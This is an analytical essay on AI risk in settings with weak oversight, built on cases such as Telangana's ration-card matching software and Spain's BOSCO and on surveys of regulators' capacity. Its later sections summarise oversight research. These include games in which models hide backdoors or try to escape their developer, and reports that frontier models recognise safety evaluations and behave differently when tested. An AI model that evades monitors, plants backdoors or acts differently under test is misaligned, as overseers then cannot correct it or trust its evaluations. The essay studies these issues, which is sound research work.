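# AI risk where oversight is weak: when moderately capable systems outmatch the institutions that check them

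## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Most work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Another argument is that the danger of an AI system depends on how capable it is compared with the institutions that oversee it. If that is right, fairly simple software can do serious damage where a regulator, a court or a welfare office is short of staff, skill, money or power. A food programme in southern India is one example.

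### The Telangana ration cards

Bismillah Bee is a widow in her sixties who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana. Her ration card let the family buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. The state cancelled the card in 2016, and in 2021 it rejected her application for a new one on the grounds that the family owned a car, which it did not. Samagra Vedika, the software that Telangana uses to check who qualifies for welfare, had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband died of cancer that same year. The journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav and the lawyer Divij Joshi told her story in the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), which Al Jazeera also published.

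The company Posidex Technologies built Samagra Vedika for the Hyderabad police in 2016, and the state piloted it in the food programme the same year. The software assembles a single profile of a person out of as many as 30 government databases, including those for pensions, land, electricity and vehicles. Clerks have recorded names and addresses differently in each, so a search for exact matches would miss many records that do belong together. The software relies instead on a technique called entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) describes in three stages:

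1. The software cleans the records, throws out pairs that plainly do not match, and groups the ones that look alike. Telangana had more than 380 million records, far too many to compare each with every other.
2. Within a group it compares records pair by pair and scores how likely it is that both belong to one person. Telangana's own presentation to the World Bank suggests that it compares name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.
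3. It clusters all the records that seem to belong to the same person.

If the finished profile includes something the programme's rules don't allow, such as a car or a regular job, the software tags the claimant as ineligible.

Lowering the score at which two records count as a match puts more strangers' cars in poor people's profiles, while raising it lets more ineligible claimants through. Amnesty International points out that a state which has paid for such a system needs to show savings, which pushes it towards catching more supposed fraud even if more people are wrongly excluded. Telangana's cutoff score is not public.

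Officials were allowed to overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but the reporters found that they often sided with it. With help from a local charity, ASEEM, Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials agreed that the match was wrong, then turned her down again, saying her family's income was too high. According to the reporters, that was also untrue.

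It is hard to establish how many people lost food this way. Telangana cancelled 1,861,171 cards from 2014 on and, as The Caravan reported, told the state's High Court that most of them were "bogus" or "duplicate". Some of these cancellations were made before the software was introduced, and many may have been correct. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India said that the state should have been more cautious and ordered it to do field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards, according to The News Minute. By July of that year the state had received 491,899 applications for a check, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The state had earlier said that the software matched a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases.

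The 7.5% is a share of the applications that officials had processed, and about three quarters of the cancelled cards never led to an application. It also combines bad matches with other mistakes. But each card covers a whole household. Figures in The South First's *No bribes, no brokers* (2025) imply a little over three people per card, so the 15,471 approvals alone represent roughly 50,000 people.

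An independent audit, a structured examination by people who neither built nor run the system, could have narrowed this down. The reporters requested the source code under India's Right to Information Act, but the state's IT department refused, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International spent 2023 working on its own audit. It thought it was unlikely to get access to Samagra Vedika itself, so it planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product underneath, feed it invented records with known duplicates, and count the errors. The product cost too much, and the audit never happened. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes this as a denial of access. Its survey found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia.

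Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system to the reporters. He said that the old in-person checks were opaque and led to corruption, and that several departments had tested the software and found it very accurate. The complaint about corruption has a basis, since Indian governments had found officials diverting subsidies long before they used algorithms. The accuracy claim is harder to believe because neither the state nor the company has published data that would let anyone test it.

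### Oversight

Oversight of an AI system can be divided into four steps: noticing what the system does, judging whether that is acceptable, deciding whether to correct or stop it, and enforcing the decision. The overseer is whoever has this task, such as a regulator, a court, an auditor, the agency that buys the system or a caseworker.

Bee's case ran into trouble at each step. Officials saw a tag on a screen and nobody visited the house, so Bee had to notice the error herself. The Hans India reported that two charities looked into other people's rejected applications and found that officials had made no field checks there either. Checking the tag required a vehicle registration number, which ASEEM and Bee had to find themselves. The officials who could have decided in her favour declined to. The Supreme Court then made a decision that applied to everyone, but enforcement fell to the state's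 own staff, who three months later had processed fewer than half of the applications.

Noticing the wider pattern took even longer. Rebelo (2025) recounts in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* that Joshi first looked into the story in 2019 and 2020 but was interrupted by the pandemic. The team then needed a grant and more than a year of information requests and field reporting. By the time they published, the software had been in the food programme for over seven years.

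Two recent papers on quite different subjects define oversight in similar ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about catastrophic risk, holds that human reviewers control a system only if they have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and some way to change what happens next. Without these, approval is "largely formal". These conditions correspond fairly closely to the four steps. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues study the oversight of AI research and define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. They also distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because an organisation with the experts and tools may still skip the work to save money or out of negligence.

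### State capacity

When the overseer is a public body, its ability to do these things is part of what political scientists call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, information, money and enforcement. The sociologist Michael Mann gave the classic version of the idea in his 1984 essay *The autonomous power of the state*. He distinguished despotic power, which lets rulers act without negotiating with society, from infrastructural power, which lets a state carry out its decisions throughout society. A king who can jail anyone at court but cannot collect a tax three provinces away has a lot of despotic power but little infrastructural power.

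AI oversight needs infrastructural power, which is the practical capacity to act on formal authority. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites Mann for the gap between that authority and that capacity. It defines a government's "ability" over digital systems as the practical power to use, understand, inspect, contest, enforce and adapt. Its example is a regulator that can order a company to be transparent but cannot tell whether the company has complied.

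Researchers who measure state capacity usually break it into parts, and three of them matter most here:

- **Administrative capacity** is the ability to run services and provide public goods, which takes trained staff and usable records. An overseer draws on it to notice and judge.
- **Fiscal capacity** is the ability to raise revenue. It pays for inspectors, for technical advice and, in a case like Telangana's, for access to the software.
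- **Legal capacity** is the ability to make rules and rulings stick, through courts and agencies that people obey.

Lists of the components of state capacity vary. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman use extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. The Niskanen Center puts these more plainly as the ability to raise taxes, maintain order and provide public goods. A later index, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *An index for state capacity* (2022), combines fiscal capacity with control over territory, the rule of law and the public goods that markets rely on.

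All of these measures are indirect. Hanson and Sigman infer capacity statistically from 21 indicators, and the series in Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) runs from 1960 to 2015. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* explains that capacity is measured indirectly partly because a state does not always use all the capacity it has. Chan and colleagues draw the same distinction for organisations. A failure of oversight alone therefore makes it hard to tell whether the overseer was unable or unwilling to act.

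A national score is also a poor guide to the capacity of a particular office. Telangana was able to link hundreds of millions of records and cancel 1.86 million cards, and India has a Supreme Court that could order a recheck of every one. But the state was weak at checking the software's output in each case before a family lost its rice. A low-capacity setting is therefore any place or office whose overseers lack the staff, skill, money, access or power their task needs, and some of these settings are in rich countries.

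### The argument in four premises

The argument needs two more terms. Absolute capability is what a system can do, measured without regard to where people use it or who checks it. The capability gap is the shortfall between what an overseer can notice, judge and correct and what the system and its operators do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes a close relative of this gap as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

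where C_AI is the consequential capability of a system in a given deployment at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The paper adds that no common scale for the two quantities exists yet, so the formula is a way of organising the comparison and cannot yield a number.

With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

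1. The harm an AI system does depends on whether somebody notices and corrects its errors and its misuse.
2. Whether somebody does so depends on the capability gap, and not on the system's absolute capability alone.
3. Many overseers have little capacity, and governments and companies are using AI under them anyway.
4. So systems well below the frontier can be dangerous in those settings, and rules aimed only at the most capable models miss them.

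Under Premise 2, absolute capability can affect risk but does not determine it alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) illustrates this by comparing governance arrangements on six dimensions. It finds strain or failure on three dimensions for the oversight of criminal sentencing tools, but on only one for the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices, which are more complex technology. Voluntary commitments by AI companies, which cover still more advanced systems, show strain or failure on all six. Strain tends to rise with capability in this sample, but a well-designed institution can limit it.

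Premise 4 is a conclusion, and it relies on an assumption that the other three don't state, that the stakes are high. A film recommender that nobody checks may annoy its users, while a ration system can leave them hungry. A reader could also accept the first half of the premise and doubt the second. Rules with a capability threshold would miss Samagra Vedika, but their drafters may have meant them for a different danger and left welfare software to other laws.

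Each premise can be disputed. Against premise 1, people who worry chiefly about catastrophe can object that some harms are irreversible, so noticing them afterwards does not help to correct them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard dispute premise 2 by arguing that the root problem is funding, because capacity appears once somebody requires evaluation and pays for it. A related view blames a lack of political will. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) complicates the same premise. In its cross-country analysis for 2016 to 2024, higher state capacity was associated with fewer publicly visible AI failures, possibly because capable governments absorb failures internally without reducing the underlying risk. The view that AI strengthens weak institutions counts against premise 3, and the first chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is about AI's power to relieve skill shortages.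 Premise 4 conflicts with the view that the most capable models are the main danger. That concern is behind the call in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) for evaluation before release, red lines and international early warning against catastrophic risks.

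## What it means for a system to outmatch its overseer

Premise 2 rests on the capability gap, which is defined for one overseer, one system in one use, and one period, such as a month. During that period the system will make some errors, and people may misuse it. The capability gap is the set of these problems that the overseer would fail to notice, judge correctly or have fixed in time, even if it worked as well as its staff, money, information and legal powers allow. A system outmatches its overseer when the problems in the gap are enough to do serious harm.

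The gap therefore depends on both the system and the overseer, so the same software can leave a small gap in one office and a large one in another. An overseer can also know less than the people it oversees without there being a gap. Central bankers know far more about monetary policy than most legislators do. But as Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, legislators with some economists on staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers about it and replace them.

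### Four ways to fall short

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to reduce an AI system's risks. The person must be able to change what the system does or undo its effects, know enough about the situation to pick the right action, have enough self-control to stay attentive and follow through, and want to do the job. Someone who meets only the first three conditions lacks the will to act, which is a separate problem from the capability gap.

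A system can outmatch its overseer in four ways. The overseer may never get the information it needs, may be unable to make sense of it, or may be able to judge any single case but have far too many to judge. These are all gaps in knowledge, but they call for different remedies. The fourth way is that the overseer lacks power over the operator.

**Access to information.** Spain's energy ministry uses software called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. After the government tightened the rules and made everyone re-register by the end of 2018, the number of approved beneficiaries fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. These figures come from *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (Free Software Foundation Europe, 2026). Some of the shortfall may be people who never applied. But the software also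 rejected a widowed pensioner who applied under the means test, even though her status entitled her to the discount whatever her income.

Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates the public sector, asked for the source code in 2018 (Civio, 2025). Spain's transparency council gave it the technical documentation and test results but withheld the code as intellectual property, and two courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. The judges noted that a mistake in such a program has a "multiplier effect" because it can deny help to thousands of people at once. They also noted that the law provided no independent authority to check that these programs work.

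Civio already had enough skill to oversee BOSCO. Its *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that it found significant errors in 2019, and the full code lets it look for others. The ruling may also help elsewhere. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing new requests that cite the ruling, and that its priorities include algorithms in social security and the public employment services.

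**Volume.** An overseer with full access and good judgment can still fall behind. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some items or rush through them. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Its examiners did not become worse at reading patents that month. Research that Naito cites suggests what happens when examiners have less time. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

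An overseer lacks understanding if it couldn't tell a good decision from a bad one even with every document and as much time as it wanted. The regulator that Engin and colleagues describe, which can order transparency but can't tell whether it has got it, may be in this position. The problem can also affect well-staffed bodies. The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test frontier models, has reported that some models complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years of experience. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, also by Rost, treats this as evidence that the models' capabilities exceed the evaluators' expertise. That may be right, but a task can be hard to do and easy to check. An evaluator who could not have broken into a test computer can still see that the model did, but lacks the understanding to judge what the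 model would do in some other situation.

**Power over the operator.** The same institute is also the clearest example of an overseer with skill but little power. It cannot force developers to disclose anything, change a model or halt a release, and those who give it early access can withdraw it at any time. As of early 2026, Parliament had not passed the bill that would make evaluation mandatory.

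Power can make up for some lack of understanding, since a regulator can order a company to switch off a system without knowing how it works inside. But the regulator still needs a reason to give the order. If it had the power to stop any system but couldn't judge which ones were bad, it would stop good systems along with bad ones or leave them all running.

Overseers often face several of these shortages together. Engin and colleagues write that states in the Global South frequently hold formal authority over systems that are made by firms with far greater technical and legal resources and run on infrastructure the states don't control. Oversight of Telangana's ration software was hampered by both a refusal to release the source code and a backlog of field checks.

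### Rost's claim about independent evaluation

Rost argues that theories of government take for granted that overseers can evaluate what they oversee without relying on its word. He calls the underlying assumption cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. His argument starts from what several familiar checks on power require:

- Officials can justify a decision to the public only if people can follow the reasons.
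- A legislature can hold an agency to account only if it can assess the agency's explanations.
- People can contest arbitrary treatment only if they can recognise it.

In ordinary institutions these checks work fairly independently. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. But all the checks need someone who can evaluate the decision-maker. Rost argues that if nobody can, they fail together, and strengthening one no longer compensates for the loss of another.

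Rost developed this claim for an imagined superintelligent system with a formal role in government, but his definition of the dangerous kind of gap is relative. He calls a gap "radical" when the overseer's ability to evaluate independently is too weak to keep the checks working. An overseer with very little capacity could reach that point with software that a competent statistician would find simple. This extends Rost's argument beyond the case he had in mind, and his distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility limits the comparison. Opacity means the overseer lacks the tools to see the reasoning, while incomprehensibility means no human mind could follow it even with full access. A weak office can hire a statistician to help with opacity, but no hire would resolve incomprehensibility.

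Some readers will think Rost asks for too much, since nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as clever as the engineers who built the plant. Citizens can likewise judge an expert body by its results. Rost accepts that this works when the gap in capability is moderate, but he argues that a far more capable agent could influence the measures people use to judge it. His reply is persuasive for a system that plans ahead, but much less so for software that matches names to car registrations. The argument about weak institutions therefore needs only a modest version of the claim, that an overseer must be able to check results without relying on the system or its operator.

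Rost also considers the objection that his conclusion is circular, since a superhuman governor was always likely to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so not everything fails them. The reply is reasonable, though he chose both the tests and the cases.

### Six kinds of opacity, and which ones disclosure cures

When an overseer cannot see what a system does, the usual remedy is to make the operator disclose more. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* distinguishes six kinds of opacity and examines whether disclosure would help with each.

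| Kind | What keeps the overseer from seeing | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps secret something that reviewers could understand | Criminal sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers could assess each item, but there are too many | More than 1,250 AI medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications, and meaning is lost on the way | The EU AI Act | Partly, if the standards process is open |
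| Epistemic | A method of checking that works in another field has no equivalent for AI | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI treaties | No |
| Adversarial | The system detects that it is under test and behaves differently | Pre-release testing of frontier models in the UK | No |
| Self-referential | The developer writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results | Voluntary commitments by AI companies | No |

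A regulator with too many devices to review can examine the riskiest first, but this is at best a partial answer to complexity because, as Rost says, whatever it leaves unreviewed stays unreviewed. Adversarial opacity is different because closer scrutiny can change how a system behaves. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Even an evaluator with a model's complete files and training records may not know how it will behave once people are using it.

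Rost mainly distinguishes epistemic from adversarial opacity, because only in adversarial and self-referential cases does the overseen party respond to scrutiny or control it. This distinction doesn't exactly separate the problems disclosure can fix from those it can't, since he also says that no reform will make an AI system's abilities countable in the way that centrifuges are. If he is right, a very powerful climate model should remain governable through disclosure, while a much less capable system that reacts strategically to its overseers should be hard to govern that way. Absolute capability would then be a poor guide to which systems disclosure can bring under control, which bears on premise 2.

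This is somewhat encouraging for places like Telangana, where the obstacles were trade secrecy and sheer numbers, because name-matching software does not behave differently when tested. Yet in answering "yes" for proprietary opacity, Rost assumes that a trained reviewer is available to read the documents, as Civio was in Spain. Where nobody can read the code, people still won't understand the system after it is disclosed.

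The typology comes from six cases that one person selected and rated, with a single case to illustrate each kind. Rost presents it as a set of hypotheses. He acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample tend to have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he can't separate the effect of capability from that of weak oversight.

### Related ideas

The capability gap overlaps with some older explanations of why oversight fails. Asking what would fix the problem helps tell them apart.

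**Information asymmetry** means that one party knows something the other doesn't. The standard treatment assumes that the overseer would understand the information once it had it, so the fix is disclosure. This describes a lack of access well, but access is only one part of the capability gap, and the other parts would remain even after full disclosure.

**Bounded rationality** is Herbert Simon's term for the limits of time, attention and reasoning under which all people and organisations make decisions, including the company selling the software. A gap opens when technology eases these limits for only one side, for example when a welfare department can process a hundred thousand claims overnight while its appeals staff still read one file at a time. Rost adds that the usual remedies work because both sides think within a shared horizon, which may not be true of very advanced systems. It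 is true of most software in low-capacity settings, where overload comes largely from bounded rationality and extra staff would help.

**Slow lawmaking** leaves overseers without suitable rules, but passing the right law does not solve the whole problem. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that 14 of the 27 member states missed a deadline to name any national authority under the act, so those countries had the law before they had an overseer. The UK is closer to the opposite case, because it has an institute but not the statute that could give it the power it lacks.

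**Regulatory capture** occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator. A captured agency may have plenty of skill and authority but use them to benefit the industry, so a bigger budget would not make it a better overseer. It lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Capture and incapacity can still make each other worse. An agency with no experts of its own may have to rely on the vendor's, which leaves it little basis for disagreeing with the vendor.

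### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real office. Suppose that an agency uses software to make N decisions a month, and that a share e of them are wrong. A share r of the wrong decisions reach a human reviewer. The reviewer recognises a wrong decision with probability d, and once recognised, it has a probability c of being put right. The number of errors left uncorrected each month is then

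N × e × (1 − r × d × c).

The three factors in the bracket correspond roughly to the ways of falling short. Volume mainly lowers r. Poor information or understanding lowers d, and a lack of power over the operator lowers c. With 100,000 decisions a month, the formula gives these results:

| Office | e | r | d | c | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong office | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1,280 |
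| Weak office | 2% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,975 |
| Weak office, better software | 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 988 |

When both offices use the same software, which makes 2,000 errors a month, the strong office corrects 720 and the weak office 25. This fits premise 2, but in the last row a weak office with more accurate software leaves fewer errors than a strong office with worse software. The two offices would leave the same number of errors if the weak one's software had an error rate of about 1.3%. A government that can't afford many reviewers might therefore do better to insist on a more reliable system, if it can tell which system is more reliable.

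Because the factors multiply, the smallest one limits what the others can achieve. Even if the weak office hired perfect reviewers and gave them full authority (d = c = 1), it would correct only 100 of the 2,000 errors, because only 5% of them reach a reviewer.

A weak office is also likely to underestimate how many decisions are wrong. Naito, whose formula for undetected errors is a simpler version of this one, notes that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. In the example, reviewers in the weak office recognise 50 errors out of 100,000 decisions, so the error rate based on its own records is one in 2,000, while the true rate is one in 50. Reviewers in the strong office recognise 800 errors.

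In the next example, the weak office still reviews 600 randomly chosen cases a month and the error rate stays at 2%, but the number of decisions grows.

| Decisions a month | Share seen | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 200 | 3 | 197 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 2,000 | 3 | 1,997 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 20,000 | 3 | 19,997 |

The software is no more capable in the bottom row than in the top row, but a hundred times as many errors remain. With the strong office's judgment and authority, the same 600 reviews would correct about nine errors a month instead of three.

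In a related result, Naito proves that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If the load grows at 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The mathematics is sound, but Naito describes the V × L ≤ C condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. He also limits his argument to fields where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patents and court filings. A benefit office's caseload is tied to the population it serves, so its volume is more likely to jump once, when the government introduces automation or rechecks everyone, than to keep growing.

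The worked example also treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. It assumes that review is random, but complaints can direct reviewers to the bad cases and raise r well above the share of cases they review. And d is unlikely to stay fixed, since rushed reviewers miss more errors.

An agency could replace some of the invented numbers with real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, which estimates d directly. The agency could estimate e by thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions.

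### Laboratory games between weaker and stronger models

AI researchers have measured something like the capability gap by having weaker models oversee stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses four games, each between a "Guard" that tries to keep control and a "Houdini" that tries to escape it. In one, the Guard looks for a backdoor that the Houdini has hidden in a program. In another, the Guard judges a debate. The other two are the party game Mafia and a simulation of an AI trying to escape from its developer.

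The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, allowing for chains in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 9.4% for the escape simulation, 10.0% for the backdoors, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

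Newer experiments suggest that the right kind of help can offset part of the gap. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested models of four sizes in every pairing of judge and agent suspected of deception. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, and small judges did worse than large ones. But a small judge stayed accurate even against the largest agent when it only extracted simple facts and a formal checking program handled the logic. A vehicle registration number played a similar part in Bismillah Bee's case, since it could show who owned the car regardless of how the software had reached its answer.

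Outside criticism sometimes helps a weaker overseer judge a stronger system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this by giving a weaker judge access to a critic that could dispute a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. The judge improved in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it. This pattern needs further testing because it rests on only five pairings.

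These results carry over to institutions only loosely. The games mostly test understanding, because a Guard sees every case and has the authority to act on its verdict. A welfare office may see one case in a thousand and lack the power to change the outcome. The Houdini is also trying to win, unlike ration software. A ministry has courts, journalists and complainants around it and can take months over a decision, so a rating for a single model has no obvious institutional equivalent.

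Writing the gap as a simple subtraction treats a stronger system and a weaker overseer as interchangeable, and the games give a reason to be careful about that. In the debate game, stronger debaters hardly changed the outcome, while better judges improved it a good deal. In the backdoor game, a more capable Houdini gained much more than a more capable Guard did, mainly because it more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Two gaps of the same size can therefore call for different responses, such as training the overseer in one case and restricting the system in the other.

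## How much oversight capacity governments and regulators have

Premise 3 is that many overseers have little capacity and that governments and companies use AI under their oversight anyway. Most of the national evidence comes from surveys in which officials describe their own institutions, and much of the rest comes from indexes that count laws and policies. Both show poorer countries well behind richer ones, but they also show shortages in rich countries. Neither directly measures how often overseers catch mistakes.

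### How governments check their own AI

The World Bank asked governments in 57 economies about their own use of AI in its AI and Data for Better Governance Survey. Among the 24 lower-income economies (12 low-income and 12 lower-middle-income), 80% had only basic means of evaluating how well their AI performs, or none.

Basic means of monitoring are tracking a project's rollout and how much people use the software. A welfare ministry with only these could report how many claims its software processed last month, but not how many it decided wrongly. In the worked example above, it would know N, the number of decisions, but have no estimate of e, the error rate. The World Bank counts assessments of service quality, cost-benefit analyses and independent audits as advanced means. Few independent audits have appeared in poorer countries.

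Only 17% of the lower-income group had formal guidelines on how civil servants may use generative AI, such as chatbots, compared with 54% of the higher-income economies. Another 48% of the lower-income group were drafting guidelines, and 35% had none. The lower-income group has only 24 governments, so 17% is about four, and a few finished drafts would raise the share considerably. Guidelines on chatbots would not have helped Bismillah Bee, whose ration card depended on a different kind of software. The 80% figure is more relevant to premise 3.

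Missing guidelines matter mainly because staff use AI tools anyway. No low-income economy in the survey had enterprise licences, which give civil servants official access, and only a third of lower-middle-income economies did. The World Bank also cites a UNESCO survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, in which 44% had used AI in their work and 9% had received guidance on it. If a court clerk pastes a case file into a free chatbot, the court has no record of what the tool produced or where the file went.

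Larger government AI systems have spread more slowly. In the World Bank's data, software for managing taxes, budgets and personnel is common at every income level, but AI is not. The governments least able to check AI may therefore also use the least of it, which would make their weak oversight less of a concern. This argument is weaker for informal use by staff, and it doesn't cover private companies.

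The World Bank argues that governments are often wrong about which skills they lack. They need people who understand how clerks work, can judge a vendor's claims and can tell when a system no longer fits the rules it applies, but they rarely need people who can train models. Such people should cost less than AI researchers, but rigid job classifications, slow recruitment and compressed pay scales make it hard for agencies to hire and keep them. Governments named poor or missing data as the most common barrier to using AI. That probably hampers oversight too, since a reviewer can't easily check a decision against records that are on paper or in another ministry's database.

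All these answers are self-reported. A digital agency may not know about an evaluation that the health ministry ran, which would make the 80% too high. The agency may also want its government to look competent, which would make the figure too low. A more serious limitation for premise 3 is that the survey covers only governments' own use of AI, whereas much of the AI in any country belongs to companies.

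### Regulators' budgets and staff

Data protection authorities usually oversee companies whose AI handles personal data. In a World Bank survey, 43% of these authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that they had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire staff and run training, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Most regulators would like more money, in rich countries as well as poor ones, so both figures may overstate the shortage, and the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

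In 2025 the World Bank compared data protection in 53 economies with the minimum practices it considers necessary for safe markets. The laws generally looked sound, but implementation and enforcement fell below the minimum in every income group, including the high-income one. The authorities supplied the information themselves. Most of the economies were in Europe and Central Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, or sub-Saharan Africa, so the result may not hold for South and East Asia.

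An established regulator can lack power over companies abroad. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a US company, €20 million for unlawfully processing the data of people in Italy, including biometric data. According to the World Bank, nobody has enforced the fine and the company has not deleted the data. In the UK, the Alan Turing Institute found that regulators of competition, health, finance and communications all had gaps in their knowledge of AI and coordinated too little with one another.

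Bodies set up specifically for AI are newer, and some exist only as plans. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) describes several of them. Chowdhury and Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne.

| Body | Staff or money |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff, alongside national authorities in the member states |
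| Bangladesh's proposed National Data Governance Authority | Likely to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning |
| Rwanda's planned Responsible AI Office | Not open as of April 2026; the national AI policy behind it needs $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million as of 2023 |

The Rwandan government had raised 1.6% of what it needed, but that figure dates from the year it approved the policy, when fundraising had barely begun. The $76.5 million would pay for the whole policy, not just oversight. The figure of a dozen Bangladeshi officials is a forecast, which Chowdhury and Das base on a decade inside those ministries. Even so, 12 is far fewer than 140, and the 140 are only the EU's central staff. Chowdhury and Das also cite an index of 40 countries in which the high-income countries lead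 the middle-income ones by more than 40 percentage points in their ability to implement regulation.

### Financial supervisors

Central banks and financial supervisors are a harder test for premise 3, because they tend to have more money and technical staff than other regulators. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on a survey of 130 of them between October 2025 and January 2026, along with 352 financial firms and 146 AI vendors. Of the authorities, 51 were in high-income countries and 79 in what the Centre calls emerging and developing economies, a broader group than the World Bank's lower-income economies because it includes upper-middle-income countries.

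Up to 120 of the authorities answered questions about the data they collect on AI in the industry they supervise:

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Fraud and disinformation that use AI | 9% | 42% | 50% |
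| Discrimination or exclusion by AI systems | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| AI systems that push markets in the same direction | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Collecting data is part of noticing, the first of the four steps of oversight. About three quarters of the authorities were not collecting data even on the simplest item, how widely firms use AI.

Half of the supervisors ranked algorithmic bias among the top five risks of AI in finance, but only six of 114 collected data on it, perhaps partly because such data is hard to gather. Of the firms that answered, 65% did not monitor their AI for bias. In many markets, a lender's model could therefore turn down the same kind of applicant for years without the lender or its supervisor noticing.

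The Centre does not break down its data-collection figures by income, so they suggest a general shortage but can't show that it is worse in poorer countries. It found that 33% of authorities in high-income countries had moved beyond pilot projects in using AI for their own work, compared with 10% in emerging and developing economies. This is a weaker indicator of oversight capacity, because a supervisor can inspect a bank's model without using AI. But authorities in the poorer group also reported more shortages of expertise and money.

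Supervisors also trail the firms they oversee. In the Centre's survey, 52% of firms were using or piloting AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. S&P Global, a credit-rating company, reports an equivalent figure of around 28% for supervisors, but describes only a handful of them testing agents on low-risk tasks.

The survey also supports the claim that companies use AI where oversight is weak. Firms in emerging and developing economies reported more deployment beyond the pilot stage than firms in high-income countries, though fewer said AI had transformed their organisation (9% against 19%). Cost is not much of a barrier to the newer tools. Just over half of all firms surveyed spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, and many of these reported mature use of generative AI and agents.

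Participation was voluntary, and the Centre warns that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If that is true of supervisors, fewer than 24% of all financial authorities track AI use.

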